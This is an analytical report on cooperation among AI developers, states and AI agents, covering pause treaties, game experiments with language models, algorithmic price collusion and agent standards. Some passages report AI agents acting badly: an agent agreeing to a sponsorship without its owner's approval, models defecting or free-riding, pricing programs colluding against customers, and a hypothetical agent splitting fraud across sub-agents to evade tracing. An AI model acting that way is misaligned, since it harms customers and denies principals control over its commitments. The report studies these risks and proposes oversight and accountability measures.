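Open-weight models cause a further problem because their developers can't take them back once they are released. Users can cheaply retrain a model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and no company can monitor what they do with it. A slowdown at the frontier delays the abilities that open models will have next year but doesn't remove the ones they already have. Any agreement on open weights therefore has to apply before release.

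### Agreement between governments

The Chinese government would have to set rules for its own developers, which would be easier if the United States accepted similar ones. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, considers binding agreement close to impossible at present. The United States sees no reason to restrict its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods.

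Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis may make agreement possible. The Chernobyl disaster led to international nuclear safety rules, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new rules for banks. They treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning that crises don't reliably produce good rules. Governments did best when they already had institutions, experts and monitoring, so the paper recommends drafting treaties and opening back-channels before a crisis.

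Waiting for a crisis is risky, since the worst AI disasters might leave nobody able to learn from them. A small crisis may also be too weak to change much. After the attack by OpenAI's agents, for example, the leading American companies signed only a voluntary accord with no limit on pace.

The US-China hotline for AI incidents, which dates from September 2026, fits the paper's idea of a back-channel. Neither government wants to mistake a runaway system for an attack, so the hotline mainly solves a coordination problem and needs little enforcement. It doesn't show either side how fast the other is advancing. Britain has proposed a compact for the G20, which has the advantage of including both countries. But in March, Wilkinson and colleagues named the G20 among several international bodies that had made no substantial progress on governing AI.

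### What inspectors would have to show

Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead reports its conditions, which include several well-funded labs in more than one country stopping on the same terms. The agreement would also have to specify what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. To make such a pact credible, inspectors would need to establish that

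- every developer near the frontier is taking part, and nobody is running a secret project;
- no participant is training models, or using unreleased ones to build their successors, faster than the pact allows;
- they would discover a violation before the cheat had built a lead worth having.

Arms control offers a partial precedent. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. Unlike a destroyed missile, a paused training run can be restarted at any time, perhaps in another building, so inspectors of AI developers would have to keep watching. To meet China's objection, they would also need a way to check compliance without exposing a developer's weights.

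Inspectors must also avoid accusing the innocent. Suppose they check two honest parties every month and wrongly accuse each 5% of the time. The chance of a year without a false alarm is 0.95²⁴, or about 29%. If every alarm ended the pact, as under a grim trigger strategy, most pacts between honest parties would collapse within a year. With a false alarm rate of 0.5%, about 89% would survive the year. Unless inspectors can be that accurate, an alarm should lead to a closer inspection before anyone resumes racing.

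## Do AI agents cooperate with one another and with people?

Like companies and states, AI agents have to coordinate. They now shop, negotiate and write software for their principals, and they increasingly deal with agents that work for someone else. Researchers have studied such dealings mainly by having language models play standard games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes. Some models cooperate most of the time and others almost never do, and a sentence in the instructions can affect cooperation as much as the choice of model.

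### Two models in a repeated game

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models play ten-round games against each other and against simple fixed strategies. The strongest model was GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

In each round of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gave both players 8 points, mutual defection gave both 5, and a lone defector got 10 while the cooperator got nothing. One of GPT-4's opponents defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the rest, so it scored 90 points and its opponent 10. If it had kept cooperating, it would have scored 72 and its opponent 82. Defecting raised GPT-4's own score but lowered the pair's total by 54 points. When the researchers told GPT-4 that other players sometimes make mistakes, it began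 to cooperate again.

GPT-4 did worse in the battle of the sexes, even by its own score. Players scored only when they chose the same option, which gave 10 points to the player who preferred it and 7 to the other. People who play this game repeatedly often take turns, so the researchers paired GPT-4 with an opponent that alternated. GPT-4 picked its own favourite every time, and the two matched in only half the rounds. It got 50 points and its opponent got 35, whereas taking turns would have given each of them 85. When asked, GPT-4 predicted the opponent's moves correctly from round 5 on, but it didn't act on those predictions. When the researchers had it predict the other player's move before choosing its own, it started taking turns.

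Later models differ from one another much more in dilemmas than in coordination games. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Their success rates in coordination games ranged from 62% to 85%, while their cooperation rates in dilemmas ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. People cooperate about 37% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

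| Model | Cooperation overall | After the other cooperated | After the other defected | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | Under 3% |

All the players knew which round was the last. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and then always defected, since nobody could punish it afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in most final rounds, while people cooperate in only 10% to 20% of them. This makes Claude a safer partner, though its principal might have preferred the extra points from defecting.

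The overall cooperation rates are rough. The larger models played only against fixed strategies, once per combination, while the smaller ones also played each other. A model that reciprocates cooperation will cooperate more when its opponents do, so a gap between a large model and a small one may partly reflect whom they played. The difference in opponents can't explain GPT-5 Nano's behavior, since it defected even against cooperators. The paper's trial counts also conflict, with 51,906 overall but 54,560 in one part alone.

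New versions of a model can cooperate much more or much less than old ones. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A company that upgrades its purchasing agent could therefore unintentionally change how the agent treats suppliers.

### Conventions in a population of models

Two agents can coordinate by taking turns, but a large population needs a convention. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether language models could form one without guidance. In a typical run, 24 copies of a model met in random pairs and each named one of ten letters. They gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five meetings but was not told that it belonged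 to a larger group.

For three of the four models, populations agreed on a single letter within about 15 rounds. Llama 2 populations took longer. Even groups of 200 reached agreement.

Any letter would have worked equally well, but the populations favoured some over others, even when individual agents had no preference. In one test with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, but their responses to experience favoured M. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Over many meetings, such differences pushed whole populations towards M, a bias that a developer would have missed by testing a single agent before release.

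The researchers then added agents that always used the other letter. In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% can overturn a convention. For the models, the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and how strongly it favoured the existing letter. The 2% figure came from a population of 48 Llama 3 agents, in which one committed agent was enough. An attacker who controlled a few agents might be able to change a convention for the whole population, though these models are old and the threshold for current ones is unknown.

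Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have recognized the game from their training data, and that agreement is trivial if agents just repeat whatever worked last time. Flint Ashery and colleagues report in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that every model they asked described the game as having one opponent. If the agents had followed the advice for that situation and stuck to the first letter that worked, different pairs would have stuck to different letters and the group would never have agreed. A memorized ending also can't explain why a minority could overturn a settled convention. The reply is convincing on these points, but the researchers accept that a model may have learned from its training data that repeating a success is sensible, so the experiment doesn't show agents inventing coordination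 from nothing.

### Sharing a lake

Unlike agreeing on a letter, preserving a shared resource requires each agent to take less than it could. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a fishing lake for 12 months. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and the stock left at the end of each month doubles, up to that limit. Together the agents can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. If they take 60, the remaining 40 grow back to only 80, and taking 60 again leaves 20, which grow to 40. The stock collapses if it falls below 5 tons. The agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and can discuss it.

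GPT-4o did best across the lake and two equivalent scenarios, a pasture and a river, preserving the resource for the full year in 53.3% of runs. Most of the 15 models never managed it. Discussion reduced overuse by 21%. When a greedy newcomer joined after three months, GPT-4o's success rate fell to 33.3%.

Survival improved significantly when the researchers prompted the agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) quotes the added sentence, which also states exactly how much the agents can take before the stock shrinks. The improvement may therefore come more from knowing this limit than from the moral idea.

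Those models date from 2024. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models in September and let them write their own laws. An agent proposes a law as a short computer program, software tests it and previews its effects, and the group votes. Laws that pass bind everyone. In an earlier extension, *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), agents elected a leader who could guide the discussion, but each agent still decided its own catch.

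Each of Rehm's five agents needs 7 units of fish a round, so the group needs 35. The table shows how often a group lasted 12 rounds without any agent starving, out of 40 runs per condition.

| Largest catch the lake can sustain | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 throughout | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the first row fits Elinor Ostrom's finding that users manage a resource better when they can change its rules. But the improvement was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for running six tests (p = 0.21).

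In the harshest condition, 28 units feed exactly four agents, so a group without savings could survive by removing one member. Agents often proposed laws to do this and then voted them down. Across all three conditions, laws whose preview named the victim passed 1.6% of the time, compared with 35.4% for catch limits. Rehm then varied when a single removal law would take effect. It passed 8% of the time if the preview named an agent to be removed immediately, and 55% if the removal would come in a later crisis. A gap remained even when voters saw the full program.

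Refusing to expel a colleague isn't obviously a failure, and many people would vote the same way. The effect of the ballot's form is more worrying, because whoever designs the ballot could decide the outcome. Starting each group with 100 units in a common treasury was a kinder solution. It raised survival in the harshest condition to 27.5%, and 10 of the 11 successful groups kept all five members.

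Letting the agents reason for longer also raised survival to 27.5%, though all the successful groups removed somebody. But *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models became free-riders in public goods games, where everyone shares the return on what each player contributes. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites this among evidence that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation. This isn't very surprising, because a model that reasons well can work out both that overfishing will ruin the lake and that a free-rider earns more.

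### Models in the AI race game

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* reported how seven language models played the AI race game that Fernández Domingos and Han had tested on people. In the game, two companies repeatedly choose between Safe development and Unsafe development, which is faster but can leave the winner with nothing. The study compared 60 records of play for each model with 340 from people.

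| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. The paper's title describes the models' policies as "extreme". The paper never defines the term, but it seems to mean that each model keeps to a narrow pattern of play, often choosing Safe or Unsafe almost every time, while people differ widely from one another. When the researchers sorted the records into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven, but every record from Claude Opus 5 fit one of two.

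Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk of a setback was 10%, and almost never when the risk was high. Such an extreme policy can be sensible. In a nine-round race at 10% risk, two companies that always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 points each, slightly more than if they always chose Safe, whereas at 90% risk they would do far worse. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe less often overall, but its rate stayed between 12% and 15% whatever the risk. A low rate of Unsafe choices is therefore weak evidence that a model adjusts its choices to the risk.

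*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) found that suitably calibrated models can reproduce how people behave on average. But similar averages can hide differences in behavior. GPT-5.4-nano cooperated at almost the same rate as people, yet about half its records fit none of the eleven patterns. Claude Sonnet 5, like people, responded mainly to its rival's last move, but that move barely predicted what GPT-5-nano or GPT-5.4-nano did next.

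Only those two small OpenAI models played races with more than two companies.

| Companies | GPT-5-nano: Unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano: Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither AI model became steadily more reckless as the number of companies grew, although most theoretical race models would predict that. This is a poor test of the prediction because the points available in each round also changed with the number of companies, and each figure rests on only 30 races. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%), while GPT-5.4-nano behaved much the same in any position.

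Instructions had a far larger effect. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own appetite for risk had hardly mattered. A deployer that tells its agent to take risks may get much more risk-taking than it expected.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers gave a comprehension test to only one model, the small Qwen2.5-7B, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Changing the story around the game also affected its play when the letter P stood for Safe, but not when Q did. Larger models would probably do better on such a test, but without one it's hard to tell whether their choices reflect strategy or misunderstanding.

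### Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

Cooperation between some agents can harm others. Two shops that both keep their prices high are cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, and their customers pay more as a result. In the best-known experiment, which Affonso also cites, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) showed that simple pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without being told to.

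Their programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error that works roughly as follows.

1. Each program keeps a table that estimates how much every possible price is worth in every situation. A situation is the pair of prices that the two firms charged last time.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random. It experiments less as time goes on.
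3. After each round, it moves the estimate for the price it charged towards the profit it just made plus the discounted value of the best option in the new situation.

Suppose two shops earn 3 each when both charge a high price and 1 each when both charge a low price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. Suppose also that after any undercutting, both pricing programs charge the low price once and then return to the high one. A shop that undercuts earns 4 and then 1, for a total of 5, but it would have earned 6 over the same two rounds by keeping its price high. As long as the programs don't discount the next round too heavily, both tables will therefore rank the high price first. Together, the programs behave like players who punish a defection and then forgive it, although neither program represents an agreement.

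Calvano and colleagues found that their programs settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

Economists disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, which critics consider too slow for most markets. Language models may need less time. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in 2024 that pricing agents based on GPT-4 quickly reached high prices in a simulated market, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected those prices.

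Researchers also disagree about why the prices stay high. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued that programs can get stuck at high prices because they stop experimenting too soon, rather than because they have learned to punish each other. If so, better programs would compete harder, whereas they might collude more effectively if punishment is the cause.

The main evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) uses as a case study of collusion. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that when two stations competed only with each other, profit margins rose if both appeared to have adopted pricing software, but not if only one had. They had to infer which stations used the software from changes in their pricing, so they may have misclassified some.

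Competition law is poorly suited to pricing programs that separately learn to keep prices high, because cartel cases usually depend on proof of an agreement and these programs never make one. Two AI developers that openly agree to slow down for safety could therefore face more legal risk than two sellers whose software keeps prices high without an agreement.

### Why agents trained with copies fail with strangers

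The pricing programs had a long time to adapt to each other. Agents that meet for the first time have no such history, and a common training method, self-play, makes it harder for them to coordinate. In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself, and in a cooperative game the copies can settle on conventions that no other agent follows.

Hengyuan Hu and colleagues illustrated the problem in 2020 with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers and are paid only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the other pays 0.9. Two copies of an agent trained together will settle on one of the nine and earn 1 every time. Another pair might settle on a different lever, and an agent from the first pair would then earn nothing when playing with one from the second. Agents that each settled at random on one of the nine would match only a ninth of the time and earn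 0.11 on average, whereas they would earn 0.9 if both chose the lever that pays 0.9.

Zero-shot coordination means working well with a new partner at the first meeting. Hu and colleagues' method for it, other-play, shuffles whatever is interchangeable in the game during training. In one game, two players score only if they pull the same lever, and nine levers pay 1 while a tenth pays 0.9. Because the nine are shuffled, when the agent pulls the fourth lever, its partner may be pulling what the agent would call the seventh. Only the 0.9 lever can't be confused with another, so the agent learns to choose it.

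The researchers also tried other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other limited hints. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored about 24 out of 25 with their own copies but less than 3 with agents from separate training runs. Other-play raised the second score to about 15, and a further change to the training raised it to about 22. In a small test playing with 20 people, an other-play agent averaged about 16 points and a self-play agent about 9.

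Other-play is limited when the partner is a person, because it teaches an agent to ignore labels that people rely on. Grand Central was a focal point for Schelling's students for reasons unrelated to payoffs, and someone faced with ten levers might pull the first. An agent that works with people therefore needs to know something about their habits. Micah Carroll and colleagues showed this in 2019 with the cooking game Overcooked, where agents trained with a model of human play did better with people than agents trained with copies of themselves. Language models may have an advantage here because they learn from text that people wrote.

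### People and AI on the same team

In an experiment by Akata and colleagues, 195 people played both games against GPT-4 without knowing whether their partner was a person. Some played against ordinary GPT-4, and others against the version that predicted its partner's move first. People who played against the predicting version coordinated more often in the battle of the sexes and earned more. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated slightly more often but earned no more. They were also more likely to think their partner was human.

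Teams of people and AI have had mixed success on real tasks. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Teams tended to beat the better of the two when they were creating something or when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse when they were making a decision or when the AI was better. One plausible reason for the losses is that people often can't tell when to trust the AI's advice, so they reject some good suggestions and accept some bad ones.

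In 2025, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported an experiment in which 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble developed ideas for new products. Individuals who used AI produced work about as good as that of two-person teams that didn't.

In most of these studies, the AI gave advice or drafted text, and a person decided what to do with it. If an agent works while its principal is asleep, the principal cannot reject a bad idea before the agent acts on it. The results on decision-making may therefore be a poor guide to how people and autonomous agents work together.

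### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues name three ways in which groups of AI agents can fail. In miscoordination, the agents have compatible goals but don't manage to act together. In conflict, their goals differ and they end up with a worse result than they could have reached. In collusion, they cooperate when they shouldn't, at the expense of others.

Deployed agents are likely to miscoordinate, because the main cause doesn't depend on any particular prompt. Agents that develop their habits separately may end up with different ones, whether they are playing Hanabi or editing the same program. Most of the experiments with language models paired copies of one model, which probably makes coordination look easier than it will be between agents from different companies. GPT-4's failure to take turns is weaker evidence about today's agents, since a single change to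 its instructions largely fixed the problem.

The experiments on conflict are harder to apply. Models will probably continue to differ in how readily they cooperate, a new version may behave differently from the last, and instructions will probably have large effects. The exact percentages are unlikely to hold outside the experiments. A model may have been trained on thousands of discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, and can recognize the game from its payoffs even if the options have neutral names. An agent that negotiates a supply contract gets no table of payoffs and seldom knows which deal will be the last. The parties to such a deal are also rarely equals, whereas every agent in GovSim has the same rights, as *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out.

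Collusion is most plausible where a few sellers set prices often and can see what the others charge, as in online retail. It should be less stable where there are many sellers or new ones can easily enter. It is the easiest of the three failures to overlook, because the agents' principals profit from it and have little reason to complain. Collusion would look like a success in a test that measures only how well the agents do for their principals.

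## What common rules could deployers of AI agents adopt?

When a shopper's AI agent deals with a shop's agent, the two need a common way to exchange messages, and each side needs some reason to trust the other's agent. Agreeing on technical standards for messages, identifiers and activity records is mostly a "battle of the sexes" game, in which every deployer gains from a common standard but prefers its own. Rules of conduct are harder to establish because a deployer whose agent lies in negotiations can profit even when everyone else's agents are honest. This makes following a rule against deception a prisoner's dilemma.

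### Competing standards for the same job

Without a shared standard, each assistant needs a separate connection to each shop. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) cites Google engineers' example of 50 assistants and 50 shops, which would need 2,500 connections. If each assistant and shop implemented the same standard once, 100 implementations would be enough.

Companies have published at least seven standards for different parts of this work. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) and poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* explain what most of them do.

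| Standard | What it covers | Who runs or leads it |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | How an agent uses tools and data | Agentic AI Foundation |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | How agents find each other and hand over tasks | Agentic AI Foundation |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Shopping and payment | A council including Google, Shopify and Amazon |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | Shopping and payment | OpenAI and Stripe |
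| Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) | Proof of an agent's identity | Visa |
| Personal Agent Protocol ("Poppy") | What a customer allows an agent to do on their account | Sierra and Meta |
| PACT | The same question of consent | Decagon |

Most of these standards can work together. An agent could read its owner's calendar through MCP and then ask an airline's agent about flights through A2A. Standards that do the same job conflict, such as UCP and ACP, or Poppy and PACT, which launched on the same day in October 2026.

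Shared control makes a rival's standard easier to accept. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, and Google started the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). Both now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Google launched the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) with several retailers in January 2026, and by April UCP's council had ten members, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

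Companies can also support more than one standard. Stripe published ACP with OpenAI and also sits on UCP's council. In the first section's battle of the sexes, a player who has to guess averages 1.2. A company that supports both standards always matches the other player, so it averages 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 3 = 2.4, minus the cost of supporting the second standard. Supporting both is therefore better than guessing if that cost is less than 1.2. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warns merchants against waiting for one protocol to win, since probably none will.

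Even partners who choose the same standard may have different versions of it. UCP handles this in four steps:

1. The shop publishes a list of the functions it supports, such as checkout, with the versions of each.
2. The agent's request points to a similar list.
3. The shop keeps the functions on both lists and picks the newest version they share.
4. It drops any function without a shared version, along with extras that depend on it.

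Version 1.0 of Poppy came out in November, but a November 17 check found that three Shopify shops and the financial company Mercury still published files in version 0.4, according to a post on a Korean developers' forum, *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026). An agent built only for version 1.0 can't use those files.

There is more information about who backs these standards than about how well they work. More than 150 organizations support A2A, by the project's own count, and some already use it in supply chains and financial services. Only 26 sites had adopted UCP, according to a caption in Rijo's September article. *個人代理協議Poppy 1.0登場 Shopify與銀行巨頭搶先支援AI串接* (葉, 2026) reports that the American lender Synchrony is testing whether personal agents can help shoppers find products and arrange instalments, but it gives no results. None of this shows whether agents that share a standard have fewer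 coordination failures.

### Identifiers, records and ways to undo mistakes

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that agents need shared infrastructure as well as individual training in good behavior, just as road safety takes traffic lights as well as driving lessons. They propose nine kinds of infrastructure.

| Proposal | What it would do | Familiar comparison |
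|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | Link an agent to a person or company | Licence plates |
| Certification | Let others check claims about an agent, such as how closely someone supervises it | Security certificates for websites |
| Agent IDs | Identify one running copy of an agent | Aircraft tail numbers |
| Agent channels | Keep agents' traffic apart from people's | Guest Wi-Fi |
| Oversight layers | Flag risky actions so that someone can step in | Bank fraud alerts |
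| Communication protocols | Let agents exchange messages | Office messaging |
| Commitment devices | Hold agents to their agreements | Escrow |
| Incident reports | Collect reports of harm from people and agents | Confidential reporting in aviation |
| Rollbacks | Cancel or undo an agent's actions | Voided card payments |

Oversight layers and rollbacks are useful to a deployer even if nobody else has them. An oversight layer could have stopped Sebastian Heyneman's agent from agreeing to the Davos sponsorship without his approval. Poppy provides some of this oversight. *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026) explains that customers can choose whether to let an agent read their account or make changes to it. But signed approvals, and payments that depend on them, were still only planned when version 1.0 came out.

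Agent IDs work only if other parties recognize them. Suppose an agent splits a fraud into harmless-looking tasks and gives each one to a different sub-agent on a different website. Each site's records would look normal, but a common identifier would let an investigator connect them.

The same records could help an attacker work out which agents are worth hijacking, and losing anonymity could discourage whistleblowers. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name and release it only when necessary, for example in a legal case.

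One concern is that a dominant company may profit from identifiers or reputation scores that don't work elsewhere. A restaurant can't move its Yelp profile to Google, and a deployer might likewise be unable to move its agent's good record to another platform.

A poor standard can also be hard to replace. Internet networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which addresses they can reach, but the protocol doesn't verify these announcements. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within Pakistan accidentally took it down around the world. Network operators have been slow to adopt a version that checks the announcements, since many of the benefits arrive only once enough others have switched. Deployers choosing identifiers now would benefit from agreeing on how they will replace them.

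### Liability, certification and platform rules

Deployers could also promise that their agents won't deceive other agents, will honour their commitments and won't collude against customers. Deployers have a common interest in a rule against deception, because they could spend less on checking other agents' claims if every agent were honest, but each is still tempted to break it. Customers, platforms or regulators have to police collusion, because sellers all profit from it and so have little reason to police one another.

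Liability makes bad conduct less profitable. AI agents aren't legal entities, so a court has to hold a person or company responsible. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave the passenger wrong information about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

That case had one obvious defendant, but if a personal agent lies to get a better price, the developer that trained it, the deployer that wrote its instructions and the customer who told it to bargain hard can all blame each other. Chan and colleagues point out that knowing who was involved doesn't settle how to divide the liability. One sensible principle is to place most of it on whoever could have prevented the harm most easily. If a selling agent misleads people because its deployer tuned it to increase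 sales, the deployer should probably bear most of the liability.

Few people will go to court over a lie that cost them $20. Certification could help them avoid dishonest agents, but only if the certifier does real checks. Suppose 900 of 1,000 agents are honest and 100 cheat, and that half the honest agents and all the cheats apply for a certificate.

| Certifier | Honest agents certified | Cheats certified | Cheats among certified agents |
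|---|---|---|---|
| Checks nothing | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| Catches 90% of cheats | 450 | 10 | 2% |

With the careless certifier, a customer would be safer choosing an agent at random, since only 10% of all agents cheat. Something similar happened with TRUSTe, which sold websites a seal for good privacy practices, often without checking the sites. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman, which found that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

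Platforms can enforce rules faster than courts because they can suspend an agent. Losing access to a large marketplace is a selective incentive in Olson's sense, if the deployer can't return under a new name. One man defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by using fake accounts to stream computer-generated music. Identity binding would make that kind of fraud harder. But platforms have their own interests. A company that earns its money from advertising may prefer rules that make it hard for agents to block ads, and a marketplace may use its rules to keep out a competitor's agents.

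### Who decides what counts as a violation?

People can disagree about what a rule against deception forbids. If a selling agent calls $100 its final offer and then accepts $90, some people would call this lying and others ordinary bargaining. An account of law developed by Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast in 2012 bears on this problem. In their account, law depends on an institution that publicly classifies conduct as acceptable or not, while ordinary participants can do much of the punishing.

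Suppose a selling agent gains 5 by cheating and loses 4 for each regular buyer that refuses to deal with it afterwards. The seller still comes out 1 ahead if one buyer boycotts it, but 3 behind if two do. The buyers also lose something by boycotting, so each wants to join only if the other will. If they disagree about what counts as deception, they may boycott in different cases and fail to deter cheating. If both accept a ruling, each knows when the other is likely to act, so the ruling works as a focal point for punishment.

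Agents have to learn whose rulings matter. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) adopts the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's definition of a social norm as a rule that people follow because they expect enough others to follow it, and because they think others believe they should and may punish them if they don't. A published code that nobody enforces is not a social norm by this definition.

*Normative Modules* (2024) describes an agent that learns which institutions have authority by comparing their rulings with the punishments it sees. Before it acts, it predicts whether its community will punish the action. In simulations with a larger number of other agents, it learned to disregard an institution that had no authority.

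An agent that learns from punishment could also pick up a bad norm. If a group of sellers punishes anyone who cuts prices, the agent may learn to keep its prices high. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that communities can enforce norms informally, without a central authority, and calls for research on how mixed groups of people and machines do so. For agents that trade, customers need a say in what the community punishes.

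### Two fair rules and no deal

Honest agents can still fail to agree because they have different ideas of fairness. Suppose the purchasing agents of two clinics, North and South, must divide 100 units of a medicine. Each submits a claim, and the supplier delivers only if the claims total no more than 100. North needs 140 units and South needs 60. North's agent divides the medicine in proportion to need and claims 70, while South's agent divides it equally and claims 50. The claims total 120, so neither clinic gets any medicine.

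| | South claims 30 (by need) | South claims 50 (equal shares) |
|---|---|---|
| **North claims 70 (by need)** | 70, 30 | 0, 0 |
| **North claims 50 (equal shares)** | 50, 30 | 50, 50 |

Both clinics would have done better under either rule. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) uses the term "normative disagreement" for differences over how to choose among outcomes that benefit everyone. It expresses each way of choosing as a welfare function, a formula that scores the possible outcomes. South's agent picks the division that makes the smaller share as large as possible. North's agent differs only in measuring each share as a fraction of the clinic's need, so it picks the division of 70 and 30 units, which covers exactly half of each clinic's need.

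An agent that cared only about the number of units would insist on its own rule only if it was confident that the other agent would yield. North would have to be more than 5/7 (about 71%) sure that South would claim 30, and South more than 60% sure that North would claim 50. But a deployer may still give its agent a firm rule, because an agent that accepts any offer is easy to exploit.

Agents can do better if they can act on more than one norm. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* reports that this flexibility improved results in simulated bargaining problems. The two clinics' agents might fall back on the midpoint, 60 units for North and 40 for South. But North's agent could then gain by pretending to believe in a 90–10 split, which would move the midpoint to 70–30, so the parties would need to agree in advance which principles count as reasonable.

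### Agreeing on bargaining rules in advance

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, worries about much larger versions of this problem, in which powerful AI systems bargain over territory or resources and a failed deal means war. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, an article for the group, Torges argues that developers should make their systems' bargaining rules compatible beforehand. More intelligence wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because choosing a common rule also requires bargaining. If North's agent proposes that the clinics choose a rule by need and South's proposes an equal vote, they still have to agree on how to choose.

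Torges thinks that today's developers are in a better position to agree because they know less about which rule will favour them. A developer that can't tell whether its customers will be more like North or South expects an average of 50 units under either rule. It has no reason to prefer one, but it loses everything if its agent and the other side's follow different rules. This uncertainty makes the problem less like a battle of the sexes and more like choosing which side of the road to drive on, where what matters is that everyone makes the same choice.

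Separately trained AI systems may well develop different ideas of fairness, as people do. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Torges reports that Western university students usually offer an average of 42% to 48%, while average offers in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Most studies also find that people cooperate less with people from other cultures than with people from their own, though distrust of strangers could also explain this.

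Developers could agree on

- a common welfare function, and how to respond when a system departs from it;
- a procedure for important negotiations;
- common instructions for the people who rate a system's bargaining during training;
- written guidelines for the systems to follow.

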